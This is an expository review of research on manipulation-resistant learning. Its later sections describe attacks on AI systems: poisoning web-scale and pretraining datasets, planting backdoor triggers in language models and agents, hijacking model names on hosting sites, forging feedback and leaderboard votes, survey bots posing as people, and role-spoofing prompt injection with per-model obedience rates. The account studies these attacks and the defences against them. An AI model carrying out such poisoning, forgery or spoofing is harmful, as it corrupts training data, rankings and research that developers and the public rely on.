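Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, set out to limit the benefit of a Sybil attack instead of preventing the attack. Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami had taken a similar approach to recommender systems in 2007 with a method they called the influence limiter. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), summarised how it works for a single target user who receives recommendations:

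1. When someone rates an item, the system records how far the rating moves its prediction of what the target will think.
2. If the target later rates the item, the system works out whether each earlier rating made the prediction better or worse, and credits or debits the rater.
3. On the next item, the system reduces each rater's influence so that the most harm the rater could do is no greater than their balance plus a small allowance, c/n.

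Here n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand, and c is the total damage the operator will accept. An account can do harm only after doing almost as much good, so its net damage never exceeds c/n, and the combined net damage of n accounts never exceeds c. This holds under mild assumptions about the attacker's strategy, whatever the proportion of honest raters. A rater who wants as much influence as possible should rate honestly.

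With this protection, the system initially ignores most of what honest newcomers tell it. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater is at most of order log(n/c), and that no method with the same protection can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. With c = 1, guarding against a million fake accounts instead of a thousand doubles this loss. The loss is unavoidable because the system can't tell a well-informed rater from a random guesser until it has seen many of their ratings. If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, a robust system has to ignore all raters.

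As Resnick and Sami acknowledged, the measure of damage also leaves out any effect a rating has on later predictions and covers only its immediate effect on one prediction. An attacker who understands the recommendation formula may be able to plant ratings that do damage later.

An attacker can do more damage by impersonating a rater with a good record than by creating a new account, because the limit on net damage applies to each account regardless of who is using it. Suppose an honest rater has built up a balance of 5 and the allowance is 0.001. An attacker who can send ratings in that rater's name can do 5.001 of damage, while a new fake account could do only 0.001. The account's net damage stays within the limit because the owner's earlier contributions offset the attacker's harm. The owner is then left with almost no influence and has to earn it again.

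### Learning for a group that nobody can identify

In a large community, the system usually doesn't know which users to protect. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) considers people who can occasionally do each other favours. The giver loses 1 and the recipient gains slightly more than 1 on average, though any particular favour may bring nothing. Suppose Bob reports that he got nothing from Alice. Alice may have done a favour that happened to bring nothing, she may have only pretended to do it, or Bob may be lying. Other users can't tell these cases apart, so a penalty based on one report could easily fall on an honest person.

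Christiano's protocol learns over many interactions which pairs should deal with each other. The honest users do nearly as well as if they had known each other from the start and dealt only among themselves. Over k interactions per user, each dishonest user causes the honest group a total loss of order k^(2/3), however large the community is. No protocol can reduce this loss below order k^(1/2), because the honest users must take some losses to find out whom to avoid. For k = 1,000, the two figures are 100 and about 32, ignoring constants. The model assumes verifiable identities, and Christiano suggests signature schemes as one way to provide them.

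Christiano (2017), in *Manipulation-resistant online learning*, takes up systems that learn from customer feedback, such as a marketplace that recommends merchants. A bad merchant might pay people to post good reviews. In each round:

1. The system learns which user is active.
2. Several "experts", which are rules for choosing a merchant, make their recommendations.
3. The system chooses a merchant.
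4. The user reports a loss, which is high if the purchase went badly.

Minimising the total reported loss would be a poor goal, because manipulators could report very low losses and hide the bad experiences of everyone else. Christiano therefore considers a set H of honest users, whose members the system doesn't know. The aim is to keep H's regret small:

regret(H) = H's total loss under the system's choices − H's total loss under the best fixed expert for H

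The best fixed expert is the one that would have given the members of H the lowest total loss if they had followed it in every round.

Not knowing H adds regret of order √(kα) per user, where k is the number of decisions per user and α is the share of manipulative users. Ignoring constants, with α = 0.1 the added regret is about 3 after 100 decisions, or 0.03 per decision. For a user's first decision it is about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound gives little protection at that point. The bound holds for every possible set H at once, so H could also be a group of people with similar tastes.

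The algorithm switches experts on and off. If H were known, the system could switch every expert off whenever a manipulator was active, so that false reports would not affect any expert's weight. Because H is unknown, the system runs a separate learning program for each expert, which chooses when to switch that expert on to make the expert's weight grow as fast as possible. If a user's false reports keep reducing a good expert's weight, that expert's program learns to switch the expert off in that user's rounds. Christiano shows that no expert can then do much better than the system on H's rounds, whichever users H contains.

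The bound gets much tighter if the system has a social graph, which records who is connected to whom. The share α is then replaced by α_E(H), the probability that a randomly chosen link with one end in H has its other end outside. If one user in ten is manipulative but this probability is one in a thousand, the added regret on a user's first decision falls from about 0.3 to about 0.03. An attacker can increase α by opening more accounts, but this increases α_E(H) only if honest users connect with those accounts.

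### When someone else writes part of a user's record

In Christiano's model, the learner receives the active user's true identity before each choice. The model therefore excludes impersonation, but its definitions still allow some inferences about what impersonation would do.

Suppose an attacker submits some of the feedback that the system records as coming from user A. As in multi-source learning, an impersonated honest user has to count as corrupt, so A drops out of H. The theorem still applies to every set, including those that contain A, but for those sets it limits the recorded loss. That may have little to do with what A experienced, so A loses any useful guarantee. The algorithm may also switch off good experts whenever A is active, and then it stops learning from A's genuine reports too.

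The remaining honest users also get a weaker guarantee. In a community of 1,000 users with 100 manipulators, α is 0.1. If each manipulator also sends reports in the names of four honest users, 500 users are outside H and α rises to 0.5. The added regret for each remaining honest user can then be about 2.2 times as large.

Impersonation does even more damage to the bound that uses a social graph, because an impersonated user already has many links to honest users, while a new fake account has few. Suppose one in a thousand of honest users' links leads to a manipulator, and attackers then impersonate 1% of the honest users without creating any new links. About 1.1% of the remaining honest users' links now lead outside H, which is 11 times the earlier share, and the bound rises by a factor of about 3.3.

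Keeping A in H and leaving out only the forged reports would give the learner many more possibilities to consider. With N users there are 2^N possible sets H. The loss from learning depends on the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to N, so the loss per decision shrinks as users make more decisions. If any report could be forged, the learner would have to consider every possible set of genuine rounds. With T rounds there are 2^T such sets, and the logarithm grows as fast as the number of decisions, so the loss per decision need not shrink at all. The system would need other evidence of which reports were genuine, such as a signature on each one, which would work as long as A kept the key secret.

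## Experiments: forging the origin of training data

Most earlier experiments on data poisoning, like the theorems, gave the attacker control of some input from the start. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get false data into the large public datasets that developers use. They found two ways to do it, neither of which involves breaking into a computer.

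### Lapsed web addresses

Many image datasets are too large to share as files, or contain pictures that the curator has no right to copy. The curator instead publishes an index of web addresses, with a caption for each picture, and users download the pictures themselves. If a domain expires after the curator collects a picture from it, whoever buys it can serve a different picture from the same address. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user see different content at the same address. The attacker can't change the captions, since they are part of the index.

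The researchers studied ten datasets. Three contain celebrities' faces (PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face), and seven pair images with captions (CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M, COYO-700M and the three parts of LAION-5B). They looked up every domain in May and again in August 2022, each time from two data centres. If all four lookups failed, they counted the domain as expired and then checked whether a registrar was selling it. Expired domains held between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images, and the older datasets generally had larger shares. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and even on its release day, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M (roughly 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000 images) for no more than $60 a year.

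Poisoning an old dataset only matters if people still download it, so Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of the ten datasets and logged the requests for a year, returning an error message instead of an image. They counted an internet address as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including some from all six, and if those images made up at least half of its requests. For CC-3M, this rule cut 2,401 candidate addresses to 64. In total, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also obtained new certificates for the domains, so an encrypted connection would not have warned users that the owner had changed.

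To measure the effect on a model, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-recognition model on it. In one test, they tried to make the model assign a chosen picture to the wrong category, and succeeded 60% of the time. In another, they tried to make a content filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. These attacks needed images with suitable captions, which the cheapest domains did not always host, but $1,000 was enough to buy domains that did.

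Carlini and colleagues showed separately that the domains were for sale, that people were still downloading from them and that replaced images can change a model. For ethical reasons, they did not combine the three steps in an attack on a real user. They also checked whether someone else had done so by searching two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In CC-3M they found one, whose new owner was a domain speculator returning advertisements. In LAION-400M more than 170 million images had changed, but none of the few thousand domains they sampled looked malicious. Only this search bears on how often such attacks happen, and it covers two datasets up to about 2022.

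Most of the maintainers responded. FaceScrub and PubFig already came with cryptographic hashes, although most download programs did not check them. By the time the researchers revised their paper, six more of the ten datasets had added image hashes. The researchers also wrote a hash-checking option for img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. COYO-700M has only a looser hash, which tolerates small changes to a picture and which an attacker can defeat. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) still had no hashes.

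### Abandoned names on hosting sites

Names on hosting sites can lapse in a similar way. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, identifies each model by its author's username and a model name. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains that after an author deletes their account, an attacker can register the username and recreate the old path. A program that fetches the model by name alone then receives the attacker's version, which may run the attacker's code. The original report, *Model Namespace Reuse* from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 security researchers, also covers the same attack on models that an author has transferred to another account.

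This can do more damage than a lapsed image domain, because the attacker replaces the whole model instead of a small share of its training data. The researchers demonstrated the method against Google and Microsoft products, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*. Unit 42 informed both companies and Hugging Face, but warned that the core issue remains for any organisation that relies on names alone. Hugging Face datasets are named the same way, so the method should work for training data too.

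### Edits timed to a snapshot

In Carlini and colleagues' other attack, which they called frontrunning, the attacker edits a Wikipedia page just before a snapshot. Developers train on these snapshots, which appear twice a month, because Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, so the attacker has to time the edit well.

The Wikipedia snapshot program worked through articles in a predictable order, so the researchers could usually use past snapshots to predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. In 18 months of edit history, they found that about a third of bad edits survived for more than an hour. From these two results, they estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median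 of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias were often more exposed because their snapshots took less time and were easier to predict.

The researchers made no edits, so all these figures are estimates from past records. They chose cautious values for the timing but did not account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its bans on abusive accounts. They doubt that a real attacker could reach such high shares. They suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikipedia adopted either change.

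Wikipedia is also a small part of modern training data. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They studied comment sections on ordinary websites instead. A dataset labels a comment with the address of the site, although a stranger wrote it, so an honest source again passes on tampered material. They estimated the chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a randomly chosen page would end with the text in a training set:

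1. Of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had a comment section.
2. When a standard tool converted the pages to plain text, 71.9% of planted comments survived.
3. Of the pages with surviving comments, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality.

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They inserted the comments into stored copies of pages rather than posting them on real sites. They acknowledge that some sites may block automated comments in ways that can't be seen in a stored copy, and that they tested only one set of filters.

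### How many forged documents it takes

The number 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Earlier work had measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger models were safer because their datasets are larger. To test this, the researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The main runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each run three times, training 72 models in total.

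The poisoned documents were meant to train the model in one narrow behaviour, writing gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although these made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

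Two further tests gave similar results. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

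This is consistent with the theorems on multi-source learning, in which harm grows with the corrupt share. Those theorems limit a model's average error, and a trigger that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the overall loss of quality and found that it grows roughly as a power of the share of poisoned text. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore needs more poison as datasets grow, but may not need more to plant a hidden trigger.

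Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, though they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. They also did not know whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. Work from 2026 addresses both questions.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. They poisoned some of the pretraining text so that the finished agent would run a harmful command when it met a trigger, and kept all the later training data clean. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned and the trigger was a kind of text that could occur naturally in users' requests, the largest agent ran the harmful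 command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. The agents performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a normal test of their abilities would not have revealed the backdoor.

But 0.1% of this dataset is about 500,000 documents. The researchers also tried 2,500 documents for a weaker version of the attack, in which the attacker has to insert a rare string where the agent will read it. The largest agent then ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in the matching run with 500,000 documents. They trained only one model at the lower rate. They also used the same amount of text for every model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their share.

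*SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an agent issue a hidden instruction to another program. Its 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model varied the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples were almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. As in Souly and colleagues' study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but this attack needed several times as many.

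Clean data can help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) kept 600 poisoned examples fixed and increased the number of clean ones. With up to 1,000 clean examples, models showed the planted persona at most 8.3% of the time on average. With 20,000, one model showed it 71.9% of the time and another 77.3%. This happened only when the clean examples were the same kind as the poisoned ones, and general instruction data almost eliminated the effect. Training runs with more clean examples also lasted longer, which may explain part of the increase.

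Graf and colleagues, in contrast, found an effect that later training mostly removed. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one brand over a rival. When 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned, the models' preference for the brand rose by about 20 percentage points. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of that increase and the largest only 2.6. Larger models were therefore less affected after fine-tuning, whereas in Hu and colleagues' study they were more affected. One possible reason is that clean conversations correct a general preference but rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they don't remove the backdoor.

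The number of documents an attacker needs therefore depends on the attack. The figure of 250 applies to making models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger, and it may not hold for other behaviour or for much larger models. It also depends on the documents reaching the model unchanged. Some developers now have another model rewrite the training text first. Graf and colleagues found that this removes gibberish of this kind, but about two thirds of false claims about brands survive.

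Still, these experiments suggest that an operator can't rely on a large amount of clean data to prevent a backdoor. If a few hundred documents are enough to create one, an attacker may need to forge only a single source that supplies a tiny part of the dataset.

### Fake clients in federated learning

In federated learning, the server accepts model updates from clients it can barely observe, so an attacker can create fake clients. *XFED* (2026) notes that attacks on real systems have typically required control of about 20% of the clients, which is difficult if the attacker has to break into each device. It describes two attacks, MPAF and PoisonedFL, that avoid this problem by using fake clients. The attacker coordinates the updates of these clients, which run cheaply in software that imitates real devices. According to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025),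 such attacks can greatly reduce a model's accuracy even when the server uses classical defences.

FoolsGold, a well-known defence from 2020, assumes that fake clients with a common goal will send similar updates. The server adds up each client's updates over time, compares these totals in pairs and gives little weight to clients whose totals point in nearly the same direction. Unlike a majority vote, this can work even if most clients are fake.

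In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) compared FoolsGold with other defences. They divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which jointly trained a small model to predict deaths in hospital. Between 2 and 15 fake hospitals joined from the tenth round of training. The researchers scored each model by the probability that it ranks a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Without an attack, scores ranged from about 0.87 to 0.89.

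With five fake hospitals sending identical random updates, simple averaging fell to 0.57. Two robust rules held up well. One takes the median value of each parameter, and the other, Krum, picks the single update that is closest to its neighbours. With ten fake hospitals, half of all participants, the results depended on what the fakes sent:

| Defence | Identical random updates | Random updates with individual noise | Updates trained on reversed answers |
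|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Krum | below 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | 0.46 (with only five fakes) | 0.89 |
| Identity check | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

FoolsGold failed when each fake hospital added its own noise. The noise made the fakes' updates less alike than those of the honest hospitals, which were all learning the same medical patterns. FoolsGold therefore treated the honest hospitals as the fakes, and by round 26 they had lost all their influence to the five fakes, although nobody had impersonated them. With less noise, FoolsGold worked and the median failed. No single amount of noise beat every rule, but an attacker who knows which rule the server uses can choose the amount to suit it.

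The identity check admits only hospitals with a signed credential from a trusted authority, such as a licensing board. It rejected all 15,785 updates from fake hospitals. This follows from the design, so the experiment confirms only that the software worked. The check does not protect against a hospital that has a credential and sends bad updates. When the two largest hospitals trained on reversed answers, the score fell to 0.41 on average. Adding the median rule brought it back to 0.89, because two hospitals out of ten are a small minority. An attacker who stole two hospitals' credentials could presumably do the same as these insiders, but Tertulino and colleagues did not test this. They also created their ten hospitals by dividing one hospital system's records. Real hospitals may differ more, which would make honest updates harder to recognise.

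Other defences do not address identity. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) gives each client a reputation weight between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 0.5, rises slowly with good behaviour and falls faster with suspicious behaviour. The server judges a client by how consistent its updates are over time, how far they are from other clients' updates and how regularly it takes part. In tests on three image datasets with 100 clients, 5% to 30% of them malicious, FLARE was up to 16% more robust than earlier methods.

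In these tests, Younesi and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that clients "cannot forge identities". Their results therefore do not cover a client that takes a new name to escape a bad record, or one that sends updates in an honest client's name. An operator who wants the protection they measured has to authenticate the clients separately, for example through device attestation.

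## Experiments: forged feedback and forged senders in language models

Developers of language models also take input from people they can barely identify. Chatbot users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, paid annotators choose the better of two answers, and visitors to public websites vote on which of two models did better. Developers treat each judgement as the view of a separate person with no stake in the result, though they often have no way to check this.

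### How votes become a training signal

Most systems that learn from comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score R. The probability that someone prefers answer y to answer x is

e^R(y) / (e^R(x) + e^R(y)).

Developers train a second network, the reward model, to produce scores that best fit the recorded choices. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the choices. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) does the same with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single answers.

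The formula doesn't depend on who made each choice. If 60 of 100 people prefer y to x, y gets the higher score. If someone then adds 40 votes for x from invented accounts, x leads 80 to 60 and gets the higher score for every user of the model. The developer can't check votes against a right answer, because an unusual preference may be sincere. Christiano's guarantees for learning from feedback assume that the system can identify the active user, which anonymous votes don't allow.

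### Reversed comparisons and planted ratings

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, measured how many comparisons an attacker would have to reverse to change a chosen answer's score. They trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on a public dataset in which people had judged which of two answers was more harmful. The attacker chose a target answer, then reversed the recorded choices that involved the most similar answers. Reversing 0.3% of the comparisons was enough to raise or lower the target's score with a 100% success rate, and it hardly changed the reward model's overall accuracy. They also used poisoned reward models to train a language model. The language model gave the attacker's chosen answer less than 1% of the time without an attack, and 93% of the time when the attacker had reversed 1% of the comparisons.

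This dataset was unusually easy to poison because it contained many near-identical answers. In a test on product recommendations, the attacker had to reverse 5% of the comparisons to succeed every time. In some simulated robot tasks, even reversing 10% succeeded only about half the time.

Three defences failed on the language data. One removed statistical outliers, another removed the comparisons that the model fitted worst, and the third, ALIBI, randomised the labels and then corrected for the noise. ALIBI did help with product recommendations. When the attacker had reversed 10% of the comparisons, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promoting a product and about 40% for demoting one.

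Wu and colleagues let the attacker choose comparisons from anywhere in the dataset, which no single annotator could do. But the full dataset has about 330,000 pairs from only 70 annotators, so the average annotator supplied 1.4% of it, nearly five times the share the attack needed. One annotator's success would depend on how many of the comparisons useful to the attack were theirs. Wu and colleagues recommend recruiting more annotators, giving each a small share of the work and taking a majority vote on every question, all of which assumes that different accounts belong to different people.

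A chatbot user has less control than an annotator over what gets compared, because the model writes the answers and the user can only rate them. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, a study with a 2026 version for the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested whether one such user could still teach a model something false. Their design has three steps:

1. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one.
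2. The attacker gives a thumbs-up when the false statement appears and a thumbs-down when the true one does.
3. The developer mixes these ratings with everyone else's and trains the model on them.

The random choice matters because training has little effect on an answer that the model always gives, and the attacker can't reward an answer that the model never gives. In a separate check, GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time. Two 7-billion-parameter models also produced it, Qwen 2.5 47% of the time and Zephyr 68%.

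The main experiments used KTO to train Zephyr on 2,000 feedback items, 200 of them from the attacker. In one, the attacker tried to make the model treat an invented animal, the "wag", as real. On multiple-choice questions, the trained model picked the false statement 51% of the time, up from 5%. The rate rose to 65% when the attacker put the question itself at the end of each prompt. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. It was still 73% with only 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. The number of planted ratings therefore mattered more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for poisoned documents. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

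The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. In free text, the model did not pick up either the animal or the false news, even with 5,000 feedback items, 40% of them planted. In a preliminary run with 5,000 planted ratings out of 10,000, the model wrote the false content 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception. With the original 200 planted ratings, 60% of the model's programs contained the security flaw that the attacker had rewarded. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to teach it a new fact. They describe the results under DPO as comparable, but the rates they give are only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for free text.

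The researchers simulated the training loop, assembling the attacker's ratings themselves and taking the ordinary feedback from a public dataset, and tested two small models. A commercial developer may filter or sample its users' ratings, and the experiments can't show how well either would work. The attacker also didn't need to forge the ratings' origin, because nothing limited how many one person could send. If the developer accepted only ten ratings from each account, sending the same 200 would take 20 accounts, and the attacker would need to make them look like they belonged to 20 people.

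### Rigged votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, votes for the better one and only then learns their names. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. Hiding the names is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite. However, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) reports that a simple classifier trained on the words each model tends to use could recognise most target models more than 95% of the time.

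They then used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who submits prompts, votes whenever the target model seems to be one of the pair, and otherwise abstains.

| Change in the target's rank | Votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

A competitor could therefore take first place away from the leading model with a few hundred votes, but would have to submit tens of thousands of prompts to get the chance to cast them. This gives the operator something to limit. Huang and colleagues estimated the cost of an attack as

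accounts needed × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the classifier.

If the site has no protection, an attacker needs only one account and spends about $440, almost all of it on collecting sample answers to train the classifier. Requiring a login through an email address, phone number or social media profile raises the price per account. A rate limit raises the number of accounts needed. At 100 prompts per account, moving a model from fifth to first would take 2,060 accounts. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out bots, add a charge for every action because attackers must pay a service to solve them. The site could also ignore prompts that someone has used before, which would force the attacker to train a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each. If this applied to every prompt, moving a model from fifth to fourth would cost about $40,000.

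These are calculations, and the researchers did not measure the effect of any check on the live site. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection and rate limits, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. An attacker with enough money could still hire real people to vote. The site's operators worked on the study and said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

The researchers also tested a statistical check that looks for accounts whose votes differ from those of ordinary users. It caught an attacker who voted at random on pairs that didn't include the target, but missed one who copied the published ranking on those pairs. The site could respond by publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copied them would stand out. Larger alterations made copying easier to detect but made the public ranking less accurate.

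Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can also raise a target model's rank by voting on pairs that don't include it. This works because Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another. If the model just above the target owes its score largely to wins over a third model, the attacker can lower that score by voting against the third model, which makes those wins count for less. In simulations where the attacker knew every model's identity, 20,000 votes cast this way raised the target by about ten places, compared with four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included it. The target still rose five or six places when it never appeared.

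In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the attacker had to guess the models' identities. An attacker with access to past votes raised the target by about five places on average, and one who knew only the published scores raised it by about three. Voting only on pairs that included the target raised it by about two places, although the researchers assumed perfect recognition in that case.

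Min and colleagues tried three defences:

- Suspending accounts that abstained 100 times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from the simpler attack. An attacker can avoid this by voting at random instead.
- The statistical check on accounts caught the strongest version of the new attack. But when the attacker cast about a fifth of the votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.
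- Discarding any vote for a model that past results gave less than a 30% chance of winning cut the gain from nine or ten places to six or seven. This would also discard some honest votes, since weaker models do sometimes give the better answer.

The third defence uses only the votes, so it works equally well however many accounts the attacker has. The first two assess each account separately, so an attacker who spreads the votes over many accounts leaves them less evidence about each one.

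### AI answers sold as human judgement

Judgements bought from a paid survey panel may be forged, although they seem safer than anonymous votes because the panel company knows whom it pays. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes online surveys while posing as a person. It picks an age, income, education and home state at random, then has OpenAI's o4-mini language model answer in that character. The program remembers its earlier answers, pauses for as long as a person would need to read each question, moves the mouse and types with occasional mistakes.

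Survey companies use attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular option, to remove bots and careless participants. Westwood's program passed 99.8% of them in 6,000 trials. One question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. Its answers were also consistent with each other. For example, characters over 65 reported having children but spending no time at children's sports events.

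The program's imitation of a human respondent had two flaws. It named the right US state capital 75% of the time, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person, and it never agreed with two items on a scale that measures a desire for chaos. He corrected the second flaw in a separate test by editing the instructions. He did not use services that defeat CAPTCHAs, so his results show how well a program can answer questions but not how easily it could join a commercial panel.

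Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others overstate the case and conflate separate risks, though they accept that AI may pose challenges for survey research. The journal that had published Westwood's study rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, a large panel company, and another used to advise it.

Westwood warns that foreign states might use such programs to distort opinion polls. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents in real panels. In a commentary on that study, *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) say that the people who deploy these agents are ordinary participants who want to earn a few dollars without doing the work. Many other participants probably use AI for only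 part of a survey. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34% of a Prolific sample admitted using it for open-ended questions. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though people also copy and paste for other reasons.

When a paid participant submits a judgement they did not form, the source label is partly true. The account belongs to a real person, who may have shown identity documents, so checking who owns it can't detect the problem. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* adds that most research platforms do little even to verify that a participant is human.

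Developers who buy comparisons to train a reward model face the same problem, because they recruit annotators through similar platforms. Westwood studied surveys, so extending the findings to comparisons is an inference. If three of five annotators on a question secretly use the same language model, the majority vote records that model's preference, and recruiting more annotators of this kind adds no information. Agreement between annotators, which buyers often take as a sign of quality, would probably rise. This can happen without an attacker, but someone who wanted to promote an answer could run a program like Westwood's from many accounts to vote for it.

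### Text that claims a false sender

A model in use also has to distinguish who sent each part of its input. A chat model receives the developer's instructions, the user's messages, its own earlier replies and the contents of any web pages or emails it has opened as one sequence of tokens. The software that runs the model starts each message with a special token and then the sender's role, such as "user" or "tool" (anything the model fetches from outside). Developers train models to obey users and to treat text from tools as information only. An attacker who can write on a web page may therefore try to make part of it look like a message from the user.

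This forgery should be easy to detect. Only the software can insert the special tokens, and if a web page contains the same characters, the software converts them to ordinary text tokens. The source labels are therefore always correct, and a model could identify every sender from the most recent special token. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains why training may not teach a model to do this. In ordinary conversations, short requests come from users and blocks of data come from tools, so a model can identify senders almost as well from the wording, or from anything that resembles a special token.

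In the test, the researchers hid a forged user message in a tool's output, with imitation markers and the wording of a normal request. For comparison, they measured how often each model carried out the same requests when the real user made them. Many of the requests were suspicious, so models often refused them even when they came from the real user.

| Model | Obeyed the real user | Obeyed the forged message |
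|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Four of the six models obeyed the forger almost as often as the user, or slightly more often. In a second test with harmless office tasks, the forged request succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). The researchers let the attacker insert any characters. Tools that remove imitation markers before passing text to the model would make the attack harder.

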